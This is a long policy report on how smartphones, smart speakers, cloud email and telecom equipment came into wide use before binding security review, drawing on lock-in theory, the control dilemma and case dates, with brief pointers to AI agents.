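# How smartphones, smart speakers, telecom equipment and cloud email spread before their security was reviewed, and what follows for AI agents

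## What it means for a technology to lock in before security review

A US law signed on 12 March 2020 created a fund to help telecom carriers remove equipment that posed a national security risk. The FCC, the federal communications regulator, designated two Chinese makers, Huawei and ZTE, as risks. By June 2026, carriers with two million customers or fewer had finished 53 of their 126 funded projects, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Carriers blamed late deliveries, a shortage of workers, slow permits and the weather.

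Three other technologies also came into wide use before anyone with the power to change them had examined their security: smartphones, smart speakers (voice-controlled home speakers with a microphone) and cloud email (mailboxes that a provider such as Google or Microsoft keeps on its own servers). Security review means examination of a technology's security by someone outside the maker, whether researchers, buyers, regulators or courts. When it comes late, people and businesses already depend on the technology. The same worry now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as sending mail, running programs or buying things. Whether the worry is justified, and how much, depends on what made the older technologies hard to change.

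### Intimate technology

All four of the older technologies are "intimate technologies", a term from the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies the social effects of technology. *Intimate technology* (van Est, Rerimassie and colleagues, 2014) sorts devices by where they stand in relation to a person. Some sit inside the body, like a brain implant. Others come between people (social media), gather knowledge about them (cameras, shopping databases) or behave like them (chatbots, robots). Its outstanding everyday example is the cell phone. Many of its concerns have little to do with security, such as robot lovers, the decline of boredom, and the pressure on athletes and office workers to upgrade themselves.

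The narrower sense that matters for security covers technologies that capture or carry details of people's private lives. Phones, home microphones and mailboxes plainly qualify. Telecom equipment, meaning a network's antennas, switches and routers, is a less obvious case, but it qualifies because it carries private calls and lets the network operator work out who called whom and roughly where the phone was. A flaw in this equipment, or a supplier under pressure from a foreign state, can expose the same private information as a flaw in the handset, and can do so for a great many customers who can neither see the equipment nor replace it.

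Van Est and colleagues give some support for counting networks. They describe the US National Security Agency's interception of telephone and internet data as one way in which powerful parties "colonize our intimate environment". Their examples are mostly devices and apps, though, so the case for counting networks rests more on what passes through them than on the origin of the phrase. Networks are also a useful comparison because the buyer of a mobile network is a company with engineers, whereas the buyer of a phone knows little about its security. If networks were also reviewed late, consumers' ignorance cannot fully explain the delay.

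### Why a design stays in place

Lock-in occurs when changing a design, supplier or practice is so difficult or expensive that people keep it even when they know of a better one. It has several causes, which tend to occur together.

Network effects are the best-known cause of lock-in. A fax machine is useless to the only person who owns one, and it becomes more useful to every owner as more people get one. A better machine that cannot exchange pages with the existing ones therefore starts out nearly useless.

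A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can get back. Suppose a household's old boiler costs 900 a year to run, while a new one would cost 600 a year to run plus 400 a year to pay for the purchase. The household sensibly keeps the old boiler, because 900 is less than 1,000, even though it would choose the new one if it had no boiler. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, describes firms with ageing machinery in the same way.

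A technology is also hard to replace when other things have to be compatible with it. Owners of personal computers who tired of DOS, Microsoft's text-based operating system, could keep their machines if they moved to Windows, but had to throw out a lot of hardware if they moved to Apple's Macintosh. On a larger scale, railway engineers who favoured a different track gauge still nearly always built to the gauge of the neighbouring line, according to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history of the idea.

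Habits and defaults can hold a design in place even when switching takes almost no effort. A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. In the 1980s, the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard from standard QWERTY to the rival Dvorak layout. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) noted doubts that many owners would ever use it.

Businesses that depend on the existing design also help lock it in. A filling station owner has money invested in underground fuel tanks and so has good reason to oppose a switch to electric cars. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects something similar around AI, with employees, service firms and infrastructure providers forming a bloc to defend the system their income depends on. That is a forecast, but businesses have long defended systems in this way. This cause differs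 from the others, such as sunk costs, because it involves active resistance to change.

### The keyboard argument

The economic historian Paul David and the economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard theory of lock-in in the 1980s. They studied path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small and accidental ones.

David's case was the typewriter. Its inventor, Christopher Latham Sholes, rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the metal typebars would jam less often, and the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines soon solved the jamming problem by other means, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributed this to three features of the wider system. Typists' skills had to match the machines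 (technical interrelatedness). Each additional QWERTY typist or machine made the layout cheaper for everyone else to use (economies of scale). Retraining a typist was expensive while changing a machine's layout was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists (near-irreversible investment).

Suppose two designs compete for users, and let *x* be the share of existing users who have design A. If each newcomer picks A with probability exactly *x*, the share drifts for a while and settles somewhere between 0 and 1, and both designs survive. Now suppose the leader attracts more than its share, so that newcomers pick A with probability *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²). If A has 60% of users, it wins 0.36 / 0.52, or about 69%, of newcomers. Its share rises, so it wins an even larger fraction of the next newcomers, until it has practically the whole market. A handful of early choices can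 settle which design gets ahead, whether or not it is the better one. In the model in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, technologies improve as more people adopt them, and chance events can lock an economy into an inefficient path that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily shift.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the QWERTY example and then the theory. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. David had relied on a wartime US Navy experiment, which seemed to show that retraining typists on Dvorak recovered its cost within ten days. They tracked down a copy of the study and described it in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while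 18 given extra QWERTY training gained 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. The averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, was the Navy's top expert on such studies, and a later investigator reported that he had run the experiment himself.

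That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists, training four hours a day, needed well over 25 days to type as fast on the new layout as they had on QWERTY. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY.

The evidence on the keyboard clearly favors Liebowitz and Margolis, although Strong's test was small and measured retraining, so it is weaker evidence of what a complete beginner would gain. Their broader objection, which matters more here, is that the phrase "path dependence" often blurs three situations. An early choice may stick and do no harm, it may stick and turn out badly in a way nobody could have known at the time, or it may stick although people knew of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it. They count only the last, which they call remediable, as a market failure, and they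 think it is very hard to demonstrate. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for it in a laboratory market in 2009 and found no case of people staying with an inferior product. They concluded that "the danger lies more in the minds of theorists", as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). David himself wrote that his story did not establish how much of the world works this way.

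The objection probably applies only partly to security. Liebowitz and Margolis trust markets to escape bad standards because users notice a better product and entrepreneurs get rich by selling it to them. A typist can feel that a keyboard is slow, but hardly anyone can notice weak encryption, and when a mailbox leaks, part of the damage falls on the people who wrote to its owner. The incentive to switch is therefore weaker than it was for keyboards, even if a better design exists and is cheap.

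According to a reference text hosted by FindLaw, economists in this tradition reserve "lock-in" for cases where a better alternative exists, people know of it, and the cost of switching is *not* high. By that standard, a carrier whose network is expensive to replace may be prudent rather than locked in. The broader meaning, in which cost holds a design in place, is more useful for security because a government that wants the equipment removed faces the expense either way. Even so, anyone who calls late review a failure has to show that a safer design was available, that somebody knew of it, and that the change was worth the expense.

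### The control dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harms exist or are coming and can still change the technology, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, while control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling reproduce this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and find that later writers cite it far more often than they engage with the surrounding argument, which includes Collingridge's own remedy of preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

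Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could have changed its design easily, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the harm from leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then too much else depended on the existing design. Liebowitz and Margolis would presumably attribute this to ignorance at the time rather than to market failure. That may be right, but the pollution harms people either way.

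Croy's main complaint is that the dilemma leaves out the middle state, where most technologies spend most of their lives and people can predict some things fairly well. Forecasters had little to go on with the car in 1908, but a forecaster looking at the electric car in 1990 could draw on eighty years of experience with cars. Security looks more like the electric car. Nobody in 2007 could have listed the flaws that researchers would later find in smartphones, but anyone who had owned a personal computer knew about viruses and stolen passwords. So for intimate technologies, lack of knowledge is often the smaller problem, and much of the difficulty is getting anyone to act on what people already suspect.

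### Warnings, binding review and the review lag

This report distinguishes research warnings from binding review. A research warning is a published finding that a product has a flaw, which the maker may fix, dispute or ignore. Binding review produces findings that the maker or operator must act on, for example because they are backed by a law, an enforcement order or a ban. A large customer who inspects a product and decides not to buy it has also reviewed it, but the maker can go on selling it to everyone else.

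Unlike researchers who publish conference papers, the regulator behind the American removal programme can penalise companies. Carriers that take the programme's money have a deadline and must report their progress every 90 days. If a carrier breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem, the regulator can demand all the money back. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a small penalty, $14,000, against a company for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises.

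How early security review seems to have come depends on whether one counts warnings or obligations. The first warning often came soon after a product's launch, while the first obligation may have come years later. Between those dates, people knew about a problem and nobody had to fix it. An early warning does not quite prove the remediable kind of error that Liebowitz and Margolis require, since it may not show what a fix would have cost, but it does rule out the defence that nobody could have known.

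Review lag is the time between a technology reaching a stated level of adoption and its first binding review. The level must be stated because the lag depends on it. If a device reaches a tenth of households in 2010 and half in 2014, and a regulator issues its first enforceable order in 2016, the lag is six years from the first level and two from the second. The lag can also be negative, as with new medicines, which regulators approve before companies may sell them.

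The lag before the first binding review makes regulators look faster than they are, because any binding review ends it, however narrow. An order about one company's misleading privacy promise ends the lag even if every technical flaw remains. The lag also leaves out the time that repairs take after an order, which for the small American carriers had already reached six years with more than half the projects unfinished. A long lag does not prove lock-in, since a product that few other things depend on may stay easy to change for years.

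## Three views of when it becomes too late to intervene

How much a long review lag matters depends on how the cost of repair changes as more people buy a product. If the cost climbs steeply, each year of delay makes repair much more expensive. If it stays flat, regulators lose little by waiting and may learn something useful. Writers on technology policy disagree about which is normal, and some think that counting years is a mistake. They are arguing about the window for intervention, the period in which a change to a technology is still cheap and politically possible. Much of their evidence comes from internet protocols (the shared rules by which computers exchange data), pollution control and bank fraud.

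### Acting before the design hardens

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, makes the case for early action using the history of the internet. The first internet protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another, and the conventions of that period affected the cost of security for decades. As early as 1976, an article warned of the problem, counting 339 computer-related crimes in 1974 with an average loss of $544,000. Policymakers mostly responded to single incidents, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network, its flaws "had effectively become locked in". Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to remember this when they consider AI, because "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely".

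They call the difficulty with this advice the "evidence dilemma", a phrase from an international scientific report on AI safety. Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave a society unprepared. They recommend gathering evidence early, through disclosure by companies, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents. They also want safety built into early designs, but much of what they recommend is gathering evidence, which demands less.

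Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, tell the technical history in more detail. They fear that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, will repeat the internet's mistakes, though they do not claim to have shown that it already has. In the 1970s the internet's users were mostly academics, who thought home access implausible and strong security an obstacle to scholarship. Two events in the late 1980s undermined that attitude. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-replicating program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those online. Around the same time Steve Bellovin published a paper on serious flaws in TCP/IP, the internet's core protocols. Computers had no way to check the stated address of a message's sender, so an attacker could pose as a machine the recipient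 trusted and run commands on the recipient.

These dates are probably a better argument for early action than general talk of windows. By 1989 the flaws were public knowledge and the network had only some 60,000 machines. The World Wide Web did not arrive until 1991, and restrictions on commercial internet traffic lasted until 1995. Replacing a basic protocol on a small network was also feasible. ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew, had permanently switched from its old protocol to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. So for a few years people knew about the flaws while the network was still a manageable size, a combination that is rare according to Collingridge's control dilemma. It is less clear that anyone in 1989 had the authority to order another such switch.

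Later repairs were slow. Ordinary web traffic was unencrypted, so anyone on the path between a reader and a website could read or alter it. HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic, became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default, and most smaller sites did not offer it at all. A site's owner had to get a certificate (a file used to verify the site's identity) and complete an installation that even knowledgeable people found too complex, and owners lost almost nothing by leaving their sites unencrypted.

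Some other upgrades have done worse. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, adds signatures to the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, so that computers can detect forged entries. Adoption is still below 10%. RPKI lets a network check that another network is entitled to the addresses it claims to serve, and reached half coverage only recently. IPv6, a new version of the internet's addressing system, became a standard in 1998 and now serves about half of users. It is weaker evidence than the others because its main purpose was to supply more addresses, and its chief obstacle was that it does not work directly with the old version.

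Bucknall and colleagues sort the causes into practical ones, such as installation costs and the need to keep old equipment working, and economic ones, such as the lack of any reward for moving first. They add a psychological cause, which is that people used to the price of an insecure product may refuse to pay more for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had the insecure product never existed. They conclude that retrofits, meaning protections added after a technology is in wide use, are hard even when the technology works. This history shows that late repair was slow. It is weaker evidence of how burdensome early repair would have been, because nobody tried it, and encryption that slows a modern computer slightly would have slowed the machines of 1989 more.

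### Letting controls catch up

Governments intervened in networking before the web took off, and they backed the wrong standard. OSI (Open Systems Interconnection) was a rival to TCP/IP, designed by committees at international standards bodies. The European Community, national telephone administrations and large vendors such as IBM supported it, and American and European authorities issued mandates for it. The committees aimed to write complete specifications before anyone had built working versions. Reconciling their members' interests made the specifications so complex that it was difficult to get different implementations to work together. By the early 1990s many of the committees were doing their own business by email over TCP/IP. The mandates faded, and OSI practically disappeared as a working system.

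The OSI effort was not a complete waste, since it produced the X.509 digital certificate, which HTTPS sites use today. The mandates show that an early mandate can fail to achieve its goal, but because they concerned compatibility rather than security, they don't show how often a security mandate would fail.

People who distrust early rules often start from the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Some of them consider it a benefit, because new products reach the public before anyone can ban them over imagined harms. They also complain that advocates of "upstream" or "anticipatory" governance seldom say what rule they would have passed. The complaint is partly fair to Bommasani and colleagues, who regret that the internet's early decades lacked "structural security reforms" but do not describe any.

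Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, explains more carefully why waiting can work. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found the tension between knowledge and control to be real but far from crippling. Millions of dirty cars reach the road before anyone cleans them up, "but control does catch up". Advocates of control "often lose these fights in the first round or two" and then start winning. The harm becomes harder to deny as the number of cars grows, and it becomes harder to claim that a remedy is unaffordable as engineers demonstrate better filters. In Parson's account, wide adoption can help the regulator, contrary to what the theory of lock-in would suggest.

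Parson attaches two conditions. First, the harm has to work through a familiar mechanism. For example, a new engine may be very unlike the old ones, but chemists already know what its exhaust does to the air. Second, the environment has to be resilient enough that the damage builds up without a sudden, irreversible collapse.

He counts two other groups of successes. In nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers built several layers of protection into a fairly small number of facilities or standardised designs, and public fear of disaster removed most political opposition to strict rules. In risky areas of biology, such as the first genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s, researchers halted work until experts had assessed the danger. Neither group is a case of catching up, and if they belong in the dispute at all, they support early action.

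Parson thinks catching up is slow or unreliable in three situations:

- Scientists have only just discovered how the harm occurs. Refrigerant gases seemed harmless until chemists worked out in the 1970s that they destroy ozone.
- The harm depends heavily on how people respond to the technology. Among his examples are the effects of smartphones on driving safety and on teenagers' social lives.
- The technology is so loosely defined that a rule aimed at its name will catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. He puts artificial intelligence in this group.

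For such risks he recommends intervening early, even if that means controlling too much, as long as regulators can later tighten or loosen the rules. His view therefore supports either side, depending on the kind of risk.

Security risks do not fit neatly into his scheme. Eavesdropping and password theft are familiar, which should make catching up feasible, but attackers, unlike pollutants, look for ways around defenses. His condition that nature be forgiving also holds only in part. A software update can protect future messages, but nobody can take back a mailbox that a thief has already copied.

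Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's effects on society to depend more on "the speed of human and organizational change" than on progress in what AI can do. If they are right, institutions would have some time to respond. They share this premise with the catch-up argument but reject the inference some people draw from it, that institutions can safely wait. They want serious reforms, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They do agree with the advocates of waiting that protecting existing arrangements for their own sake has drawbacks, and give the resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, and his two positions are consistent because a technology can change society slowly while its own design quickly becomes hard to change.

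### Who can change the installed base, and who pays

A third group of writers thinks the age of the installed base (all the devices, accounts, connections and equipment already in use) matters less than whether anybody has the power and a reason to change it. Bucknall and colleagues use the history of HTTPS to show how hard retrofits are, but it is also good evidence for this view. While most of the web stayed unencrypted, payment pages used HTTPS because the payment card industry, which had money at stake and the power to set conditions, required it.

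The rest of the web followed after three changes from outside. The Let's Encrypt service made certificates cheap and easy to get, browser makers began warning people who visited unencrypted sites, and the US government told its agencies to support HTTPS on all their websites by the end of 2016. None of these changes depended on the window of the early 1990s still being open. A few browser makers reach nearly everyone who uses the web, so they could put pressure on millions of site owners by changing the default in a few products.

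Cash machines are the standard example of why it matters who pays for fraud. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2007) compares the rules in the United States, where the bank was liable for the loss, with those in the United Kingdom, where the customer was. American banks therefore had a reason to make their systems secure, while British banks had none. Britain later reversed its position. A liability rule can change a bank's incentives however old its machines are, and the regulator does not need to know which technical fix is best.

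Protocols such as DNSSEC and RPKI pose a harder problem, since no single party bears the loss or controls the repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopting a secure protocol costs a network 20 and gains it 1 for every other network that has also adopted. The first adopter loses 20, and a network breaks even once 20 others have adopted. If there are 100 networks and all of them adopt, each gains 99 and is better off by 79, but no network has an incentive to go first.

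Chan, Dash and colleagues observed in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (2006) that several secure designs existed for routing traffic between networks, but that there had been little progress in adopting any of them. They called the feasibility of adoption the greatest hurdle, and simulated internet providers that adopt a protocol only when it serves their own interests. The problem of getting a product past its first few users, when its value depends on having many, is usually called bootstrapping, as in Ozment and Schechter's *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006).

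The first adopter loses money whether the old protocol is two years old or twenty, so its age is not the obstacle. Timing still matters, because persuading 20 networks to move together is easier when there are 100 networks than when there are tens of thousands. Both explanations apply to ARPANET's change of protocol in 1983, since the network was small and one organisation ran it.

Collingridge's own remedy, to prefer choices that are easy to undo, fits better here than the early action he is usually cited to support. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options alive, preferring systems in which a mistake does little damage before somebody notices it, and choosing options with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be wrong. Where that cost is unknown, he advised choosing whatever has the lowest fixed costs,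 because less money is lost if the choice is a mistake. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure are warning signs. Collingridge found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing built from prefabricated parts, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

By this standard, a phone that can receive software updates is a better choice than one that cannot, even if nobody knows which flaws the updates will have to fix. But whoever controls the update channel can change every phone, including an attacker who takes control of it.

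Croy objected that reversibility costs money and that its cost is hardest to estimate when Collingridge wants people to pay for it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Without an estimate, a developer cannot decide how much reversibility to pay for. Croy also thought that less flexible designs could be reasonable when a problem is urgent, and proposed the weaker rule that some of the options under development should be easy to correct. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted affected people to take part in decisions but did not explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful companies.

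The objection about price seems right for a wholly new kind of technology but weaker for security. Software makers have decades of experience with updates and can estimate the cost of running an update service in advance.

### The disagreement as one inequality

Most of this disagreement fits into a single comparison. Early action is worthwhile if

*p* × *R* > *E* + *q* × *M*

where

- *p* is the chance of serious harm if nobody acts early;
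- *R* is the cost of late repair, including the damage people suffer before the repair is complete;
- *E* is the cost of acting early;
- *q* is the chance that the early action is misdirected, like the OSI mandates;
- *M* is the cost of misdirection, which consists of the burden of the wrong rule plus the expected late repair that the rule fails to prevent.

The left side is the expected cost of waiting and the right side is the expected cost of acting. The comparison assumes that a well-aimed early measure prevents the harm completely, which favors early action.

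The numbers in this example are invented, and costs are in millions of dollars. Serious harm has a 0.3 chance of occurring, and late repair costs 200, so waiting costs 0.3 × 200 = 60 on average. Early action costs 20 and has a 0.25 chance of being misdirected. A misdirected rule imposes a burden of 20 and leaves the expected repair cost of 60 in place, so *M* is 80. Early action therefore costs 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40 on average, which is 20 less than waiting. The table changes one number at a time.

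| Invented case | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of early action | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 60 | 40 | Act early |
| Late repair costs 1,000 | 300 | 100 | Act early |
| Late repair costs 80 | 24 | 31 | Wait |
| Early action misdirected half the time | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| The maker decides, and bears only 40 of the 200 | 12 | 28 | Wait |

Advocates of early action, such as Bucknall and colleagues, mainly argue that *R* grows with the installed base, as in the row where late repair costs 1,000. At that value, waiting becomes the better choice only if *q*, the risk of misdirection, reaches 0.875.

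People who expect controls to catch up instead think that *q* is high early on, when regulators are guessing, and that *R* can fall as engineers learn to make cheaper remedies, as they did with car exhausts. The row with a repair cost of 80 shows that a fall in *R* can justify waiting even if *q* stays at 0.25.

The last row illustrates the cash-machine argument. Early action saves 20 when everybody's costs are counted. But a maker who bears only a fifth of the cost of late repair will still choose to wait, because the maker's expected cost is 12 for waiting and 28 for acting. The technology's age and popularity are the same in this row as in the starting numbers. A government could correct the maker's decision by making the maker liable for the whole loss, without specifying anything about the design.

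Collingridge's remedy adds an option that the inequality leaves out, which is to make the product easy to update from the start. Suppose this costs the maker 5 and reduces the cost of late repair from 200 to 80. The expected total is then 5 + 0.3 × 80 = 29, compared with 40 for early action and 60 for waiting. Making the product easy to update remains the cheapest choice as long as it costs less than 16. Croy objects that, in the early days of a technology, nobody may be able to tell whether this step will cost 5 or 50.

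The inequality also treats the decision as a single choice between now and later, but its terms change over time. Waiting tends to raise *R*, since there is more to replace, and to lower *q*, since people learn what is wrong. This trade-off is the control dilemma. The disclosure rules that Bommasani and colleagues recommend are attractive because they are an early action with a small *E*, meant to lower *q* before anyone has to choose a more expensive measure.

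### What the evidence has to decide

None of these writers puts a number on any of the terms for a phone or a mailbox, and a history of four technologies will not produce exact ones. It can still show whether the terms were large or small, and in which direction they moved:

- **Did late repair cost more than early repair?** A slow repair is not enough to show this, since an early repair might have been slow too. The best test would be a case in which some buyers made a change before they had installed much equipment and others made the same change afterwards. If the late movers paid only a little more, the argument for haste is weak.
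- **Could anybody change the installed base without the users' help?** If one company could repair most of the devices in use by sending out an update, a long review lag may have done little lasting damage to the design. If thousands of owners each had to act, the lag matters more.
- **What made that party act?** Companies sometimes repair products because a law or a large customer requires it and sometimes because of bad publicity. If most repairs followed a change in who bore the loss, governments should probably worry more about liability than about timing.
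- **What could no repair undo?** Stolen messages and recordings stay stolen. Where most of the harm is of this kind, catching up is a poor strategy even if the repair itself turns out to be cheap.
- **How often did early measures miss?** People remember the early rules that failed conspicuously, like the OSI mandates, and the ones that worked so well that they now seem obvious. A fair count would have to include rules that quietly became irrelevant.

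The four technologies provide a good deal of evidence about *R* but little about *q*, because they were reviewed late and so had few early rules that could have been misdirected. Evidence about misdirection has to come mostly from early rules and design choices elsewhere, and from the few that did apply to these technologies. Selecting cases this way also affects *p*, because products that escaped early review and never caused serious trouble are unlikely to appear in a history of security failures. Such a sample will tend to make waiting look more dangerous than it usually is.

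## How far adoption ran ahead of review in the four technologies

We should check that review was late before assessing the effects of late repair. This requires four dates for each technology: when it went on sale, when it reached a stated level of adoption, when someone first published a serious warning about it, and when it first underwent a binding review.

For phones and speakers, adoption by a quarter of the population is a reasonable starting point, since by then a product has spread well beyond enthusiasts.

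### Smartphones

Edison Research's survey *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) reports that 10% of Americans aged 12 and over owned a smartphone in 2009. The share rose to 14% in 2010, 31% in 2011, 44% in 2012 and 53% in 2013. It reached 91% in 2023 and has hardly changed since.

Smartphone ownership passed a quarter somewhere in the jump from 14% to 31%, and other surveys help to date the crossing. comScore's *U.S. Smartphone Penetration* (2010) put ownership at nearly one in four Americans in September 2010. Nielsen's *Mobile Snapshot* found smartphones in the hands of 28% of mobile subscribers in the third quarter of that year, a higher figure because it excludes people without a mobile phone. Pew Research Center's *Mobile phone ownership* reported that 85% of American adults had a cellphone that September, and 28% of 85% is about 24%. Smartphone ownership therefore probably passed a quarter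 of the population in late 2010, and Edison's 2011 survey was the first in its series to find it above that level.

The first warning came more than three years before that. Apple released the iPhone on 29 June 2007. *Security Evaluation of Apple's iPhone* (Miller, Honoroff and Mason, 2007), dated 19 July, described a way to break into it remotely. Their employer, the security consultancy Independent Security Evaluators (2007), said the work took two weeks part-time.

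The attack began when the owner opened a malicious web page in the phone's browser. The page ran the attacker's code with full administrative control, and the code sent the attacker copies of the text message log, address book, call history and voicemail data. An iPhone recognised Wi-Fi networks by name, so an attacker could also set up a network with the same name and encryption type as one the owner already trusted, wait for the phone to join it, and insert the code into any ordinary page.

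The researchers told Apple and proposed a fix. Apple released one by 1 August, just before Charlie Miller was due to present the attack at a security conference (Vaas, 2007, *Mega Apple Update Squeaks iPhone Patch In Before Black Hat Disclosure*). The fix came about five weeks after the phone's release.

No government had required Apple to do this. The first binding review of a phone maker was of HTC, which customised the software on the phones it sold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, announced a settlement with HTC on 22 February 2013. It was the FTC's first case against a mobile device manufacturer, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Settles Charges in First Case Against Mobile Device Manufacturer* (2013). The order became final on 2 July and required HTC to patch millions of devices.

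Smartphones existed before the iPhone, and in 2010 Nielsen still found slightly more American smartphone owners using a BlackBerry (30%) than an iPhone (28%). The iPhone's release in June 2007 is therefore a convenient approximation of when smartphones launched. The launch date does not affect the lag, which is measured from the adoption date.

### Smart speakers

Amazon began general shipping of the Echo, a $180 cylinder with an always-ready microphone, in July 2015 after months of public testing. *Will the Internet listen to your private conversations?* (Liedtke, 2015) reported that same month that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wanted the FTC to set security standards for internet-connected microphones and cameras and strictly limit how companies stored and used the data they collected. An FTC attorney said companies should collect as little personal data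 as possible and delete it quickly, but this advice was not binding. Amazon responded that the microphone came on only after a button press or a spoken wake word, that a blue light showed when it was recording, and that users could delete their recordings.

These worries were about what the device might do, and a demonstrated attack took two more years. Earlier researchers had started an Echo from an external memory card, using electrical contacts on its base, and published their method with some speculation about how to go further. Barnes (2017), in *Amazon Echo Rooting*, completed the attack and gained full control of the software. An attacker with physical access to the speaker could install a program that streamed live microphone audio over the internet while the Echo kept working normally and showed no sign of tampering.

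Barnes reported the flaw to Amazon in May 2017 and published it on 1 August. By then Amazon had fixed it in the 2017 model, but the 2015 and 2016 models would stay vulnerable because the flaw was in their hardware. The attack required physical access, so it was much less serious than the one on the iPhone. It mattered most for second-hand speakers and those in places where strangers could handle them.

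At the start of 2017, 7% of Americans aged 12 and over owned a smart speaker, according to Edison Research. The share rose to 18% in 2018, 23% in 2019 and 27% in 2020. A separate survey by Edison Research (2020) and the broadcaster NPR, taken after the December 2019 holidays, found that 24% of adults owned one, so ownership passed a quarter around the start of 2020. The share reached 33% in 2021, then grew much more slowly, to 35% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

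Formal complaints started well before ownership reached a quarter. Consumer Watchdog, another campaign group, asked the FTC to act against Amazon and Google over deceptive marketing and children's privacy during Maureen Ohlhausen's term as acting chairman, which began in January 2017. Other privacy advocates complained in 2019 that Amazon kept children's voice recordings for too long. A federal court order followed on 19 July 2023, according to Tech.co's *Amazon Hit With $25m Fine Over How it Handles Children's Data*. The order imposed a $25 million penalty and required Amazon to delete recordings on request.

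### Cloud email

Google and Microsoft report their users worldwide, so their totals can't be converted into a share of American adults. Google opened Gmail to its first users on 1 April 2004 and reported 425 million active users in June 2012 and a billion in February 2016. Businesses moved their email to the cloud later. Microsoft launched Office 365, its subscription package of mail and office software, in June 2011, and reported more than 60 million monthly business users in late 2015 and more than 200 million in October 2019. Those figures include people who use any part of the package, so they somewhat overstate the number of active mailboxes.

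Privacy groups objected to Gmail within days of its launch, mainly because Google scanned messages to choose advertisements. The best-known early warning about security was a June 2009 open letter in which 38 researchers and privacy experts asked Google to encrypt Gmail connections by default. Google did so in January 2010, again without being ordered to.

In October 2011 the FTC finalized an order against Google over Buzz, a social network that Google had added to Gmail in 2010 and that could make public the people a user emailed most. The order required Google to undergo outside privacy audits every two years for 20 years. It was binding, but it covered how Google used mail data for another product, and the FTC had not examined how well Google protected the mailboxes themselves. The first obligation specifically about security came in December 2024, when the American cybersecurity agency,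 CISA, ordered federal civilian agencies to apply set security settings to their Microsoft cloud accounts. That order did not apply to mailboxes outside the government.

### Telecom equipment

For telecom equipment, the useful adoption date is when a supplier's equipment entered a network that a large part of a country depends on, because people don't buy network routers the way they buy phones. One well-documented case is BT, Britain's former state monopoly, which still ran large parts of the country's telecom infrastructure. In 2003 BT began a £10 billion upgrade, and Huawei wanted to supply some of the equipment. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by a group of British parliamentarians with access to secret evidence, describes what happened next.

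BT told government officials about Huawei's interest in 2003 and signed the contract in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006, and did so then because they needed approval to check the equipment. BT began installing it in January 2007. By 2013 Huawei also supplied O2, TalkTalk and Everything Everywhere, and the committee wrote that the company's equipment "permeates" Britain's fixed and mobile networks.

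By then the intelligence services had described the danger in private. The Security Service told the committee in January 2008 that the Chinese state might, in theory, use weaknesses in the equipment to gain some access to BT's network. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for the government, warned that such an attack would be very hard to detect or prevent.

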